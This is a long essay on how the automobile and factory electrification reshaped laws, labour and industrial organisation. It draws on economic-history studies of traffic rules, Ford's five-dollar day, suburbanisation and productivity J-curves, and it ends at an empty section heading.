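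New York City's police issued one of the first modern traffic codes in 1903, when horses still pulled most of the vehicles there. William Phelps Eno, a wealthy resident who had long complained about carriage jams, wrote it. Slow vehicles had to keep near the kerb, and a driver about to stop had to raise a hand or a whip.

Early speed limits for cars also followed the pace of the horse. According to *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), a history of the contest between pedestrians and motorists, the median state limit for cities was ten miles an hour in 1906. Indiana allowed eight miles an hour that year, and its limit was still no higher than ten in 1919. Norton points out that such limits cancelled the car's main advantage, since people bought cars to go faster than a horse.

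Number plates and driving licences had precedents too, but mainly for vehicles for hire. London had numbered its cabs and licensed their drivers for generations. New York State extended registration to private cars in 1901, and by 1918 every state except Minnesota required it (Eli, Hausman and Rhode 2021, *Transportation Revolution*). Private carriages had presumably gone unregistered because a witness could usually catch up with one.

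Driver licensing spread much less evenly. Massachusetts and Missouri introduced it in 1903, but South Dakota had none until 1954. Britain required all drivers to have a licence from 1904 but did not require a driving test until 1935. These places had much the same cars, so the car did not determine when licensing began. Still, every American state eventually licensed drivers, and it is hard to imagine them all doing so for people who drove horses.

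### Who the street was for

These rules did not change the purpose of a street. Around 1910 most city people regarded it as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others, including pedlars and children at play. A motorist who drove faster than a horse and hurt somebody was to blame. In 1913 a Chicago judge ruled that the city's streets "belong to the city, not to the automobilists". Another Illinois judge later struck down a town's requirement that people cross at right angles or on crosswalks.

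More than 210,000 Americans probably died in traffic accidents between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, and many residents wanted to restrict cars. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions in 1923 for an ordinance requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Local car businesses paid for a large campaign against the ordinance, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. In a survey of police chiefs by the magazine *American City*, 318 were in favour of governors and 161 were against.

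Norton argues that the Cincinnati vote, more than anything else, taught the car industry that it had to change what people thought streets were for. Rules alone had failed. Cities had been painting crosswalks since 1915, but most pedestrians ignored them. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with parasols.

Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Motor clubs and safety campaigners applied the word to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block. In 1921, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed offenders cards explaining that cutting corners had been "permissible when traffic was horse-drawn" but that conditions had changed. At a safety parade in New York, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

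The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents and sent back statistics on who was at fault. Before the first completed forms had come in, George Graham, who proposed the scheme, announced that pedestrians caused most accidents. Five large newspapers used the word "jaywalker" or a variant in 124 articles in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922.

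The law then changed in Los Angeles. The city's Traffic Commission was a coalition dominated by car interests, and its president was the top regional salesman for the car maker Studebaker. In 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, who drafted a traffic ordinance that took effect in January 1925. On downtown streets, pedestrians had to keep to crosswalks and obey the signals or pay a fine. McClintock said the old common-law rule, which gave pedestrians and drivers equal rights in all parts of the road, "must give way".

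The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations explained the rules every night. Police then blew whistles at offenders and sent them back to the kerb as a crowd watched. Because few people went to court, judges had little chance to defend the old rights. The industry helped make the ordinance a model for cities across the country.

This was a fundamental change rather than an adjustment of the old rules, because the street acquired a new purpose. Norton's account may give lobbyists slightly too much credit. The automobile club's own organiser admitted that the new rules were not hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population, and fast drivers could clear a road without any law. The car did force some decision, since fast traffic and children's games could not safely share a roadway, but requiring a speed governor on every engine was another option. Great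 Britain has never made it a general offence to cross an ordinary street in mid-block. Since 2023, police in California have been able to stop someone for it only when there is an immediate danger of a collision.

### Who pays for an accident

The nineteenth-century rule on makers' liability came from a case about a mail coach accident. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court refused damages to a driver who was hurt when his coach broke down, because the contractor responsible for repairs had a contract with the Postmaster General but not with the driver. American courts followed the rule but allowed exceptions for dangerous goods, such as the one New York's highest court made for mislabelled poison in 1852.

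Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was riding in it when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it. Under the mail-coach rule, Buick owed MacPherson nothing because it had sold the car to the dealer, not to him. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), the New York Court of Appeals held Buick liable for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a product counts as dangerous if it is reasonably certain to injure people when carelessly made, so its maker owes care to whoever will foreseeably use it. He wrote that precedents "drawn from the days of travel by stage coach" did not suit modern travel.

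Cardozo presented this as an application of the old exception, but it eventually covered almost every manufactured product, so a series of small adjustments produced a new principle. The car was a good occasion for the change because makers bought parts from suppliers and sold to drivers through dealers. But other goods raised the same problem, and the House of Lords reached a similar result in 1932 in a case about a bottle of ginger beer. Massachusetts had plenty of cars but kept the old rule until 1946.

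Massachusetts moved much faster on insurance, and from 1 January 1927 nobody could register a car there without a policy covering injuries to other people. Until then, someone injured by a driver with no money might win in court and collect nothing, as might someone injured by a carter. Insurers campaigned against compulsory insurance elsewhere. Many states preferred the approach Connecticut had adopted in 1925, under which drivers did not have to prove they could pay for damage until they had had an accident. Britain made insurance compulsory nationwide in 1930, but New York did not do so until 1956, and New Hampshire still lets most drivers go without it. In 1946 the Canadian province of Saskatchewan began paying accident victims regardless of who was at fault.

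### Who pays for the road

Roads in the horse era were mostly a local matter. In much of the United States, farmers worked on them for a few days each year or paid a small tax instead. The League of American Wheelmen, a cyclists' organisation, began a national campaign for better roads in the 1880s, and the federal government opened a small road office in 1893, when the country had hardly any cars. Farmers joined the campaign after the Post Office began delivering mail to rural homes in 1896, partly because the Post Office could refuse to deliver along bad roads.

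The Federal Aid Road Act of 1916 brought federal money for road construction, matching what the states spent. North Jersey History Center's *The Triumph of the Automobile* attributes the political pressure for road building to the growing number of car owners and the influence of manufacturers. That is probably right for the 1920s, but the 1916 act paid only for rural roads that carried the mail. To qualify, a state had to set up a highway department. The First World War interrupted the programme. A second act in 1921 concentrated the money on no more than 7 per cent of each state's roads, so that the funded roads would form a network.

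Oregon introduced the first state fuel tax in 1919, at one cent a gallon, and spent the proceeds on roads. By 1929 every state had one. The car made this new institution possible, because people who drove further paid more and the state could collect the tax from a few fuel distributors. A tax on oats for horses would have worked less well, since farmers grew most of their own.

Eli and colleagues describe fuel taxes and registration fees as a ready source of money for road building. But they warn that cause and effect are hard to separate, because car owners supported road building and new roads increased car sales. Britain began taxing petrol in 1909, ten years before Oregon, and also set the money aside for roads at first. It stopped doing so in the 1930s but kept the tax, so tying fuel taxes to road spending was a political choice.

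### The assembly line and the five-dollar day

In 1908 the Ford Motor Company had 450 employees and made 10,607 cars. Outside machine shops supplied the parts, which rarely fit exactly, so skilled men filed and shaped them by hand. These men organised their own work and often hired their own helpers, as craftsmen did in most American industries. By 1913 Ford had about 14,000 workers and made 248,307 cars. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) describes how this happened. Ford decided to make only the Model T and had its parts made so precisely that nobody needed to fit them by hand. Managers then rearranged the factory so that the work came to the worker. Moving assembly lines appeared only in April 1913 and reached final assembly that October. Most production workers were still not on a line at that point, but the lines increasingly set the pace for everyone else.

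A new worker could learn most of these jobs in minutes, and people hated them. To keep an average of 13,623 people at work in 1913, Ford had to hire more than 50,000. Most of those who left just stopped coming, and the company counted them as having resigned after five days' absence. On an average day a tenth of the workforce was absent, so 1,300 or 1,400 replacements were doing tasks they did not know, in a factory where one slow worker delayed the next.

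In October 1913 Ford raised pay by 15 per cent, simplified the pay scales and took away foremen's power to dismiss workers at will. Turnover fell and then seems to have risen again. In January 1914 the company cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raised minimum daily pay from about $2.34 to $5.

Ford called the raise profit-sharing and at first limited it mostly to men over 22. It soon added a requirement that they had worked there for six months. Ford also claimed a say over workers' households. Its Sociological Department sent 150 inspectors to their homes, and a man could lose the extra money for drinking, gambling, untidiness or failing to save.

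| Ford Motor Company | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workforce | 13,623 | 12,115 | 18,028 |
| Workers who left | 50,448 | 6,508 | 2,931 |
| Turnover per year | 370% | 54% | 16% |
| Net income (million dollars) | 27.1 | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Price of a Model T | $600 | $550 | $490 |

Ford expected the plan to cost $10 million in its first year, half its forecast profit, but profits rose and the car got cheaper. According to one contemporary calculation, the factory made 15 per cent more cars a day in 1914 with 14 per cent fewer workers, or about a third more cars per worker. As the working day was also an hour shorter, each worker's hourly output rose by half. The true gain was probably larger, because Ford had also begun making parts that it used to buy.

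Raff and Summers ask whether this was an efficiency wage, meaning pay above what a firm needs to fill its jobs, which pays for itself because people stay longer or work harder. Ford clearly paid more than it needed to, since thousands of men queued outside in freezing weather, where police turned a fire hose on them. But lower turnover explains little of the gain. Suppose replacing a worker cost $30, about a week's pay. After adjusting for the recession, which had also made people reluctant to quit, daily turnover fell by about 0.52 percentage points. That would save 16 cents per worker per day, or about 6 per cent of the cost of the raise.

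Raff and Summers put more weight on effort and peace in the factory. Absence at Ford fell from 10 to 2.5 per cent. One foreman recalled that managers wanted twice the work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". Raff, in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, first published in 1988, rejected the efficiency-wage explanations as implausible. He argued that Ford was sharing profits with workers who could have stopped production by acting together.

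Either reading supports the reorganisation claim, because the employment contract had to change before the new production method could work well. But the five-dollar day was one company's solution. Other Detroit car makers kept hiring at the going rate, and some benefited from the crowds of job-seekers Ford attracted.

### Carriage makers, car makers and credit

According to a widely repeated count, the number of American companies building carriages fell from 13,800 in 1890 to 90 in 1920. Many were small workshops, and some turned to repairs or car bodies, so far fewer owners and workers must have been ruined than the drop suggests.

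Some of the carriage trade's leaders did well out of the car. William Durant, who founded General Motors in 1908, had run one of the largest carriage companies in the country. Studebaker, a leading wagon maker, began its petrol-car business mainly by selling cars made by E-M-F, a Detroit firm it later bought, according to Klepper's *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (2001). Suppliers had an easier time than builders of complete carriages, as the historian Thomas Kinney has argued. Henry Timken, a carriage maker, patented a roller bearing for wagon axles in 1898, and the company that made it later supplied the car industry.

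The car industry is a partial exception to Schumpeter's remark about stage-coach owners and railways. Klepper traced the background of every American car maker from 1895 to 1966 and sorted them into four groups: established firms from related industries, new firms started by people who had headed such firms, new firms started by employees of existing car makers, and entrants with no comparable experience. AcaWiki's *The fates of de novo and de alio producers*, a summary of another study of the industry, lists bicycles, carriages and engines as the main trades that firms came from. Established firms had an advantage at first. Klepper (2002), in *The capabilities of new firms and the evolution of the US automobile*, notes that established firms usually outperform newcomers but that new firms were unusually successful in cars.

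Most American car makers did not last, even though car sales grew enormously. Their number peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to 9 by 1941. Klepper argues that larger firms gained more from research because they could apply each saving to more cars, so early entrants grew until latecomers could not make a profit. He attributes Detroit's dominance to four successful early firms that happened to be in the area and to the companies their former employees founded. Detroit's population grew sixfold between 1900 and 1930.

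Manufacturers also changed how people paid for cars. Families had bought sewing machines and pianos by instalments since the nineteenth century, and in 1919 General Motors opened its own lending company. By the mid-1920s Americans bought most of their cars on credit. As with roads, the influence ran both ways. Loans let people buy cars they could not have paid for at once, but a lending subsidiary was worth setting up only because so many cars were being sold, as *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025) points out.

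### Highways and suburbs

American cities spread out after the Second World War. Between 1950 and 1990 the population of the country's larger metropolitan areas rose by 72 per cent, while the number of people living inside the 1950 boundaries of their central cities fell by 17 per cent. A simple comparison of areas with more and fewer highways could wrongly suggest that highways caused this spread, because fast-growing areas also demanded more highways.

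*Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (Baum-Snow, 2007) uses a highway map that the federal government approved in 1947 to predict how many highways each of 139 metropolitan areas would receive, then compares those predictions with what happened to the areas' centres. The planners wanted to link distant cities and serve trade and defence, and the law behind the plan did not mention commuting. A city could therefore get several highways simply because it lay between other places. The number of planned highways was unrelated to how fast an area had been growing, whereas the number that governments actually built was related to it.

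One new highway through a central city cut its population by about 18 per cent. Without the interstate system, Baum-Snow estimates, central cities would have grown by 8 per cent and had about 11 million more residents in 1990. Highways account for about a third of the cities' decline relative to their metropolitan areas. Other researchers attribute part of the rest to white families leaving as black families arrived, to crime, and to the desegregation of city schools.

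Freeways drew people to the suburbs by shortening journeys, but they also made life nearby worse, especially by cutting neighbourhoods in two. Brinkman and Lin (2022), in *Freeway Revolts!*, used a model of Chicago to estimate that this damage accounted for a third of freeways' effect on central-city decline. Baum-Snow (2011), in *Urban Transport Expansions, Employment Decentralization, and the Spatial Scope of Agglomeration Economies*, found that jobs moved less than homes did.

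The United States had 19 cars for every 100 people in 1929, but in 1950 only 341 miles of what would become the interstate network existed as limited-access highway. Construction sped up after Congress agreed in 1956 to pay 90 per cent of the cost. Cities in many countries spread out as people got richer and travel got faster, so the car probably made some suburban growth very likely. But government decided to route highways through city centres and to offer the subsidy that made them hard to refuse.

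### The same car in other countries

Institutions also affected how many cars there were. In 1913 Britain had 36 per cent as many motor vehicles per person as the United States, but by 1929 it had only 14 per cent as many. Britain was not falling behind in everything, since its number of telephones per person rose from 17 to 25 per cent of the American level over the same years. Canada, a closer comparison, had 54 per cent as many motor vehicles per person as the United States in 1929. In 1919 Manitoba had fewer than half as many cars per person as North Dakota, just across the border.

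Eli and colleagues trace part of the gap to the price of the Model T, which they collected from newspaper advertisements in 18 countries in 1914 and 19 in 1922. The car cost 20 to 150 per cent more outside the United States, because of tariffs and because Ford had trouble producing it as cheaply elsewhere. They also report that *Early 20th Century American Exceptionalism* (Cheng, Crucini and colleagues, 2019) attributes most of the American lead to trade barriers and to more expensive petrol combined with lower incomes abroad. Tariff law therefore influenced how many cars a country had, and how strong its motoring lobby was, before that country decided what to do about its streets. In 1929 New Brunswick and Nova Scotia together had 52 miles of paved road, compared with 388 in neighbouring Maine.

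### Counting the jobs

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated in 2017 that the car created 6.9 million net jobs in the United States between 1910 and 1950, equal to 11 per cent of the 1950 workforce. It counted about 7.5 million new jobs, including work in making, selling, fuelling and repairing vehicles and in industries that relied on them, such as road haulage. The losses, about 600,000 jobs, were in trades such as carriage and harness making. People often quote the net figure as evidence that AI will create more work than it removes.

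The individual counts are plausible, but their total doesn't measure the car's net effect on employment. According to Eli and colleagues, the car industry employed 1.8 per cent of American manufacturing wage earners in 1914 and 5.1 per cent by 1929. The American workforce grew by about 25 million between 1910 and 1950, mainly because the population grew, and most of those people would have looked for work even without cars. Some would have driven wagons, and others would have worked on railways or in shops closer to home. Finding the net effect requires an estimate of what they would have done otherwise, like the one Olmstead and Rhode made of how much labour American farming would have needed without tractors.

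The job total also depends on which trades are counted. A hotel on a main road counts as a gain, but an inn that closed when coaches or trains stopped bringing guests may not be counted as a loss. Including jobs less directly tied to the automobile makes the total larger, and there is no obvious place to stop.

A large share of the 7.5 million drove, sold, fuelled or repaired vehicles, none of which the engine could do for itself. The horse had lost its work, but the number of paid drivers grew because cheap road transport attracted so much new traffic and every lorry still needed a driver. The figure is good evidence that a labour-saving machine can create jobs for people, but it shows little about what would happen with a machine that could also do those jobs.

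## Why some technologies pay off only after work is reorganised

Ford's moving assembly lines depended partly on electric motors, which let managers arrange machines to suit the work. Twenty years earlier, most American factories had arranged their machines around a steam engine. Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, but American factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s. This delay is the best-known historical support for the claim that some technologies pay off only after work is reorganised. In *Computer and Dynamo* (a dynamo is a machine that generates electric current), the economic historian Paul David used the delay to explain why computers had spread so widely by the late 1980s but done so little for measured productivity.

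### One engine, then many motors

A nineteenth-century factory usually had a single source of power, such as a water wheel or a steam engine, which turned iron or steel "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. The whole network turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. Estimates of the share of engine power needed just to turn the shafting range from a third to three quarters. Workers spent much of their time oiling shafts and tightening belts. Fire could spread through the belt holes between floors, and a broken engine stopped every machine.

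At first, manufacturers put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but the weavers would hardly have noticed a difference. One shoe factory in Maine still drove its line shafts this way in 1962.

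In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups and give each group its own motor and short shaft. A foreman could switch off a group that had no work, and machines that did related jobs could stand together in one department. Architects also gained some freedom in laying out factories. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power from one engine.

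The last step was unit drive, with a motor on every machine and no shafts. Managers could place machines in the order the work reached them and move one without stopping the others. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been. Factories became lighter and cleaner, and more had a single storey, because the roof no longer had to hold up heavy shafting.

Unit drive looked like a poor bargain to anyone who thought of electricity as a substitute for steam. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. It saved energy, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so using a quarter less would have cut costs by less than 1 per cent. The gain from higher output was far larger. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker, summarising manufacturers' reports, said that electric driving often raised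 output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. If labour and plant make up half the cost of a product, 25 per cent more output from the same labour and plant cuts the cost of each unit by 10 per cent. Crocker's figures are probably high, because they came from firms pleased enough with the results to report them.

Engineers understood most of this by 1904, but unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. Owners had little reason to scrap factories that were still in good condition. Most machine tools still came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range to take a motor. Cheap power also arrived late, because it depended on large electric utilities. Motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909,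 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929.

### The surge of the 1920s

Economists usually measure the payoff by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. A later version, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, gives an average of 6 per cent for the 1920s. Growth in output per hour worked also rose, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 per cent in the 1920s.

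Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. Capital per unit of output had risen in all 17 groups that David and Wright compared for 1899–1909, but it fell in 15 of them during the 1920s, and tended to fall most where firms had electrified most. This fits the engineers' account well, because work that moves faster through a lighter building needs less capital per unit.

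But the labour market changed too. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years before. Employers hired more carefully and tried harder to keep people. David and Wright argue that the surge came from the combination of two largely separate developments, in power and in the labour market. The 5 per cent figure therefore overstates what electricity would have done alone, and nobody has separated the two effects convincingly.

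British factories electrified later than American ones but caught up by the end of the 1930s. TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before 1914 to 1.9 per cent in 1924–1937, and capital per unit of output fell in every industry group. The pattern was similar to America's, but the gain was much smaller. David and Wright suggest that this was partly because American high schools were turning out people who could follow written instructions and adapt to new routines, while Britain's apprenticeship system was in decline and nothing had replaced it. If they are right, some of the complementary investments that mattered were ones no factory owner could make. Britain also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, so schooling is only one of several possible reasons.

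### Why makers and users both invest too little

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard model of this process in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). It has one maker of the technology and many industries that use it. The central assumption is that improvements in the technology and complementary investments by its users each increase the return on the other. Cheaper, more reliable motors increase the return on redesigning a factory's floor plan, and redesigned factories buy more and better motors.

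An example with two factories and one motor maker shows the problem. Suppose the maker invests an amount *z* in better motors, at a cost of 2*z*², and each factory redesigns its work by an amount *T*, at a cost of 2*T*². Each factory's output is worth (1 + *z*)(1 + *T*), which it splits equally with the maker. A factory weighs its half of the benefit against the cost of redesign and chooses *T* = (1 + *z*)/8. The maker receives half the value from both factories, so it chooses *z* = (1 + *T*)/4. Together, these give *z* = 0.29 and *T* = 0.16. A single owner of all three firms would count the whole benefit and choose *z* = 0.71 and *T* = 0.43. Compared with no investment or redesign, the separate firms gain a total of 0.72 after costs, while the single owner gains 1.14.

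Both sides invest too little because each pays the full cost of its own investment but gets only half of the result, and when one side invests less, the other has less reason to invest. A different split doesn't solve this, since a larger share for the factories means a smaller one for the maker. The factories also affect each other. If a third one joins, the maker has more to gain from quality and raises *z* to 0.44, which leads the first two to redesign a little more. The first two benefit, but they may never have heard of the third and have no way of paying it to join sooner.

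Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that markets left alone tend to produce too little innovation, too late. A large customer that commits early can help, as the American military did for semiconductors. Suppliers sometimes solved the problem themselves. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company, an electric utility, announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering work for free, in effect paying for some of the users' *T*. Makers of general-purpose tractors later faced the same problem.

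One weakness of the model is that *T* is only an amount of money, as if every firm knew what to spend it on. In practice, working out the new arrangement is often the hard part.

### The same parts in a new arrangement

In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark examine why good engineers can miss a new arrangement of familiar parts. They distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components fit together. When a company that makes ceiling fans installs a better motor, it changes a component. If it designs a small portable fan, it can use much the same motor and blades, but their sizes, positions and effects on each other are all different. Henderson and Clark call this architectural innovation. They argue that it is especially hard for established firms, which stop thinking about how their product fits together once their departments,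 meetings and ways of solving problems are built around one arrangement.

Henderson and Clark's "Architectural Innovation" (1990) studies the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. It uses sales and research costs for every development project in the industry between 1962 and 1986. The industry went through several generations of equipment, and the leading firms in one generation kept failing in the next, usually after spending heavily on it.

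Kasper Instruments, for example, supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In these machines, the mask that carries the pattern touches the wafer. The next generation left a tiny gap between the two during exposure. The parts were nearly the same, but accuracy now depended much more on the mechanism that set the gap. Kasper's engineers treated the gap as an extra feature of their existing machine. They blamed customers' complaints on the customers' own mistakes, and when they examined a successful machine by Canon, they decided it was a copy of theirs. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

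The textile mill with motors in its basement had likewise changed a component and kept the architecture. The comparison has limits, because Henderson and Clark studied firms that designed a product, while most factory owners only bought motors and had to rearrange their own production. Owners also had engineers and utility salesmen telling them what to do. Still, Henderson and Clark's idea explains why firms with plenty of money and every reason to invest can spend it on the wrong thing, which the model of *z* and *T* does not. It also helps explain Schumpeter's observation that stage-coach owners generally did not build the railways.

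### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation takes time that people would otherwise spend producing things. Statisticians count those hours but usually not the result, because a new procedure or floor plan does not appear in the accounts as a product. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how this distorts productivity figures. A firm that spends two years reorganising around a new system can look less productive during that time than it is.

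| Year | Hours spent producing | Hours spent on redesign | Units per producing hour | Total units | Measured units per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 800 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 11 | 990 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 12.5 | 1,250 | 12.5 |

Measured productivity falls by 20 per cent in the first year and has not quite recovered in the second, even though the firm is no worse at its work. If each hour of redesign is valued at the 10 units it displaced, true output is 1,000 units in year 1 and 1,090 in year 2, so productivity never fell.

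Later the error reverses. In year 3 the firm is earning a return on redesign work worth 300 units a day, which the statistics never counted as investment. Suppose that investment has to bring in 20 per cent a year to cover wear and a normal profit. Then 60 of the 250 extra units are the return on it, and the real improvement is 19 per cent, not the measured 25. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high afterwards, and its graph dips and then climbs like the letter J.

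Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9 per cent higher than the official level if it counted the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software. They infer the size of these investments largely from share prices, reasoning that if investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, it must own something the accounts leave out. That seems reasonable, but a share-price bubble or monopoly profits would also raise a firm's value above its recorded assets.

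The J-curve is mainly about measurement, but an older model by Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, describes a slowdown in output itself. Each new general-purpose technology first leads firms to invest in compatible equipment, and output grows slowly or even falls until enough of that equipment exists. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, warn against treating such a slowdown as a law. Early theorists designed their models to produce a slowdown, and assumed that only one general-purpose technology is in use at a time and that everyone recognises it on arrival. In reality several overlap, so one may be paying off while firms are still adapting to another.

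A poor technology would also give slow early returns, so an early dip may not show that a technology is following a J-curve. The difference should appear later, as good redesigns spread and firms that copy them have a shorter and shallower dip. Testing the argument therefore requires evidence on users' results over a long period.

### Historical tests

The most direct test comes from the French cotton industry. Families spun cotton at home until mechanised spinning arrived around 1800 and moved the work into plants, so the plant records cover only producers that used the new technology. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024), in *Technology adoption and productivity growth*, collected plant records by hand from French archives, from the early years of mechanisation and the decades that followed. They compared spinning with metalworking and papermaking, where plants already existed and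 improvements did not require owners to rethink how they organised production.

Early spinning plants all had the new kind of machine, but their productivity varied enormously. Over the following decades average productivity rose strongly, mainly because the worst plants disappeared. In the other two trades, productivity rose across the whole range of plants. Juhász and colleagues attribute the difference to trial and error over matters such as plant layout. The first owners had to guess, many guessed badly, and later entrants copied what had worked.

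The wide gap between the best and worst users is better evidence for the reorganisation claim than a slow start would be, since a poor machine would have held everyone back. But war and blockade disrupted French trade in the early years, and cotton mills, which needed imported fibre, relied more on foreign supplies than paper mills or ironworks did. Some of the weakest plants may have survived for a time because of wartime conditions, not because owners were still learning.

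Technologies can also spread slowly because owners already have older equipment. *Gaining Steam* (2024), by Richard Hornbeck and co-authors, used census records to follow American flour and lumber mills between 1850 and 1880, when steam was getting cheaper relative to water power, and compared places with good and poor sites for water wheels. Steam spread faster where water was scarce, and new mills accounted for much of its adoption. Owners who already had a water wheel were slow to switch, even when a newcomer would have chosen steam.

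Steam spread slowly and unevenly, even though, as Devine points out, factories that changed from water to steam kept the same shafts, belts and layout. Hornbeck and co-authors argue that existing owners were slow to switch because they had already paid for their dams and wheels and would have had to pay again for an engine. So delay, and even the success of newcomers over established firms, can happen without work being reorganised. The French results are better evidence that reorganisation matters because they compare firms that had all adopted the technology.

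The best-known test for computers is *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), by Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt. They combined data on computer investment and output at about 300 large American firms between 1987 and 1994 with a survey of how those firms organised work, including whether employees worked in teams and decided their own pace and method. Computers, this kind of decentralised work, and skilled staff tended to occur together, and firms with the combination were more productive than the separate effects would predict. In a 2000 summary, Brynjolfsson and Hitt wrote that firms which combined computers with decentralised work were about 5 per cent more productive than firms with neither. A firm that bought computers but kept its old practices could end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

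The weakness of this evidence is that well-run firms might simply do more of everything that works, including buying computers and trusting their staff. The survey also recorded work practices only once, so it can't show that a change in organisation came before a change in productivity. *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, avoids part of this problem by comparing workplaces within Britain. Those owned by American multinationals got more output from their computers than those owned by other foreign firms, and the same was true of British workplaces after an American firm took them over. Country, law and workforce were the same, so the likely difference is how the new owners managed people. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's summary puts the extra gain from computers at about 5 per cent, which is useful but much smaller than the gains of the 1920s.

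*Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, by Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, uses census data and the length of high-voltage power lines in each US county from 1910 to 1940 to estimate how electrification changed employment. Power companies built lines where industry was already growing, so a simple comparison of counties would exaggerate the effect. The researchers therefore use only the variation in lines that came from an area's potential for hydroelectric power, which depends on rivers and slopes. The average expansion of the network raised the share of a county's workers who were factory and machine operatives by about three percentage points and lowered the share who were farmers by about two. This is good evidence that electricity itself changed what people did for a living, but it does not show how much of the change came from redesigned factories, since a county with cheap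 power could also attract conventional ones.

### Does electricity fit the definition?

Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas challenged the standard example, electricity, in *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004). They took patents that publicly traded American companies held in the 1920s and traced citations to them from 1976 to 2002. If electricity had prompted inventions across the economy, later patents from many fields should cite the electrical ones. Instead, electrical patents had fewer citations than others, from a narrower range of fields, and the citations stopped sooner. Chemical patents did better on all these measures.

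Bekar and colleagues reply that patents are a poor record of this kind of influence. Someone who patents a washing machine does not cite the dynamo, and people cite a technology less as it becomes more common. Most of the new factory layouts were never patented. The citations also date from fifty years after the patents, and the sample excluded computers and communications for lack of data. These are strong points, but Bekar and colleagues also argue that missing evidence can cast doubt on the label and can disprove it only in narrow cases, such as felt-tip pens, where someone could list every use and find a close substitute for each. That makes the label very hard to refute for anything as widespread as electricity.

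*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) examines productivity in Swedish industry. In broad industries that used electricity for many purposes, electrification had a clear effect on how much firms produced from each unit of energy. This supports electricity's importance, but energy was a small part of costs, so the finding is little help in judging the larger gains from reorganisation. Petralia (2018) describes attempts to identify general purpose technologies from patents as inconclusive. Either no technology meets the theoretical criteria, or existing measures cannot detect one that does.

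The international record is probably the most serious challenge to the dynamo story. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread. On this evidence the American surge was unusual. Defenders of the dynamo story can reply that other countries lacked American schools, wages or management, and David and Wright's comparison with Britain gives them some support. But if the productivity gains required all of those things at once, the American 1920s show that such a surge is possible but are a poorer guide to what usually happens.

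### Steam's small early contribution

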